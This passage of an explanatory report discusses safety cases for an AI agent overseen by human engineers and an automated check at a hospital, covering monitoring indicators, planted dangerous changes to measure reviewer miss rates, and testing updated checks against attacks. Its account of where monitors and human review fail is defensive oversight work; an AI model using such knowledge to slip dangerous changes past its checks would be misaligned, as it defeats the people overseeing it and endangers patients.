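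That extra claim fits in the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, which use "side claims" to justify the step from the evidence to the conclusion. In the hospital's case, the side claim would state the dependence between the check and the engineers and cite the test that measured it. Their template for automated monitors also lists overzealous guards as a possible defeater, and wrongful blocks belong under that defeater. The template does not cover a human acting as one of the guards, so the hospital would have to write that part itself.

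Lee and colleagues suggest a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Part of the argument is that tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version. This is a weak test if the samples are small. If the old check missed 11 of 100 dangerous changes and the new one missed 18, the difference would not be significant, even though the number getting through may have risen by more than half. The hospital should use another of their patterns, which requires confidence that any decline is smaller than a stated margin.

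These templates hold the numbers but don't help much with finding the assumptions behind them. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects on the safety of AI and autonomous systems. Only one, about AI in an ambulance service, used a method for understanding the wider system of people, tools and tasks around the technology.

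*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) proposes a way to fill this gap. Analysts use two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how well a design helps people anticipate and control the system in different scenarios. They record the conditions under which each assumption holds, then repeat the process at planned points in the system's life and whenever a signal suggests an assumption has failed.

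The hospital might record the assumption that engineers can see what a script will do before they approve it. If a new version of the agent starts calling scripts stored elsewhere, that assumption fails and the miss rate based on it is no longer valid. The process would prompt the hospital to measure the rate again before an outage revealed the problem.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives analysts questions to ask at each point where a person and an AI exchange information. The questions cover whether the AI's output might be unstable or hard to understand in time, and whether people might rely on it too much or ignore it. Each answer can become a defeater in the safety case.

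### Monitoring in service

Safety cases tend to be weakest after a system enters service. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the 112 studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring in operation. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson likewise say in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* that current practice handles design much better than operational safety.

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) attaches "safety performance indicators" to the claims in a safety case for self-driving vehicles. Unlike the evidence that supports a claim, these indicators are used to detect that the claim may be false. Lagging indicators count harm directly, while leading indicators, such as sensor faults, can give a warning before harm occurs. If an indicator shows that a claim no longer holds, the operator has to respond, possibly by taking the whole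 fleet off the road.

The hospital could use these indicators and thresholds:

| Indicator | The case assumes | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes | 1.0 a month | There are 5 or more in a month |
| Planted dangerous changes that engineers approve | 30% | They approve 8 or more of 15 in a quarter |
| Known dangerous changes that the check misses | 11% | It misses more than 150 of 1,000 |
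| Time spent on each reviewed change | About 30 minutes | The monthly median falls below 20 minutes |
| Reviewed changes that engineers reject | About 3% | They reject none in three months |
| Dangerous proposals from a new version of the agent | 10 in 10,000 | There are more than 15 in 10,000 |

The thresholds have to balance false alarms against missed warnings. Five or more harmful outcomes will occur in about 0.4% of months if the true rate is 1.0 a month, and in 97% of months if the rate has risen to the limit of 10. A month without harm is weak evidence that the rate is low, because even at a rate of 3 a month, about 5% of months would have no harmful outcomes.

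**Planted errors.** Five planted changes a month would give 15 a quarter. If engineers still miss 30% of them, they will cross the threshold by bad luck in 5% of quarters; if they now miss 60%, they will cross it in 79%. As before, the planted changes should be ones that the check has already missed. The hospital can change only the text that engineers see, as Anthropic's researchers did, so that the planted changes never take effect.

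Engineers would see a real dangerous change about once every three months, so the planted changes would still greatly outnumber the real ones. The measured miss rate therefore applies only while the planting continues.

**Review times and approval rates** are easier to collect but harder to interpret. An engineer who spends half an hour on a change may have been on the phone for most of it. A single month without a rejection is also weak evidence of careless review. If engineers normally reject 3% of changes and review 100 a month, they would still reject none in about 5% of months. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept. An engineer who approves everything within seconds should prompt a conversation, even if the team's average looks normal.

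**Updates.** A new version of the agent should first run in a shadow trial. If it makes 15 dangerous proposals in 10,000, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 23 in 10,000, just inside the range that the case assumes. If it makes more than 15, the hospital has to recalculate.

An improved check needs testing on attacks the old version caught as well as those it missed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested a strengthened version of Claude Code's check on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Testing only on attacks the old version missed would not have revealed these new failures.

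Monthly thresholds may also be too slow to catch a bad update. Koopman and Widen warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before anyone could reverse it. Forecasts that treat failures as random and independent would not predict such a cluster. The hospital should therefore update the agent on a less critical part of its network first and keep the old version ready to restore. Delaying every update isn't safe either, since an update may fix a dangerous fault.

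### What to look for when reviewing the case

Someone who reviews this kind of safety case should look for these errors:

- **"Human oversight" without a number.** The case should give a miss rate and a wrongful intervention rate for the actual task, and say how many trials support each. If it gives neither, the reviewer can recalculate the result with no benefit from the human and see whether the system still meets its limit.

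- **Assumed independence.** One example in Bloomfield and colleagues' report has two cameras that each detect 85% of vehicles, and a claim that both will miss a vehicle only 2% of the time. That is simply 15% × 15%. They do ask for evidence of independence, and with "high" dependence on the THERP scale the figure would be nearly 9%. Reviewers should look for any place where a case multiplies two miss rates and ask who tested both safeguards on the same cases.

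- **A miss rate measured under observation.** The case should say what the engineers knew about the drill, how long their sessions lasted and how common the planted errors were.

- **More precision than the data allow.** The 17% miss rate from 52 real cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In a case study by Lee and colleagues, two people who assessed the same government tender were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a person paired with an AI 2.8% of the time. The evidence came from 200 synthetic tenders, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points can't show much. Agreement isn't accuracy either, because two reviewers can agree on a wrong answer.

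- **One safeguard taking credit for another.** The hospital's engineers and check together produce 2.2 harmful outcomes a month, which looks excellent next to 10 with no safeguards. But the check alone produces 1.2. Koopman and Widen call a similar problem a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a car safer overall and hides the fact that its self-driving feature makes it more dangerous. The reviewer should ask for the result with each safeguard removed in turn.

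- **An average that hides who is harmed.** Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that halve the number of deaths, but with every remaining victim a child getting on or off a school bus. The hospital's total could similarly fall while the remaining outages all affect intensive care. The case should set separate limits for the wards where an outage could kill someone.

- **No search for contrary evidence.** People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. The case should list the tests that failed, the inputs that would reverse its conclusion, and the reasons for rejecting the other arrangements.
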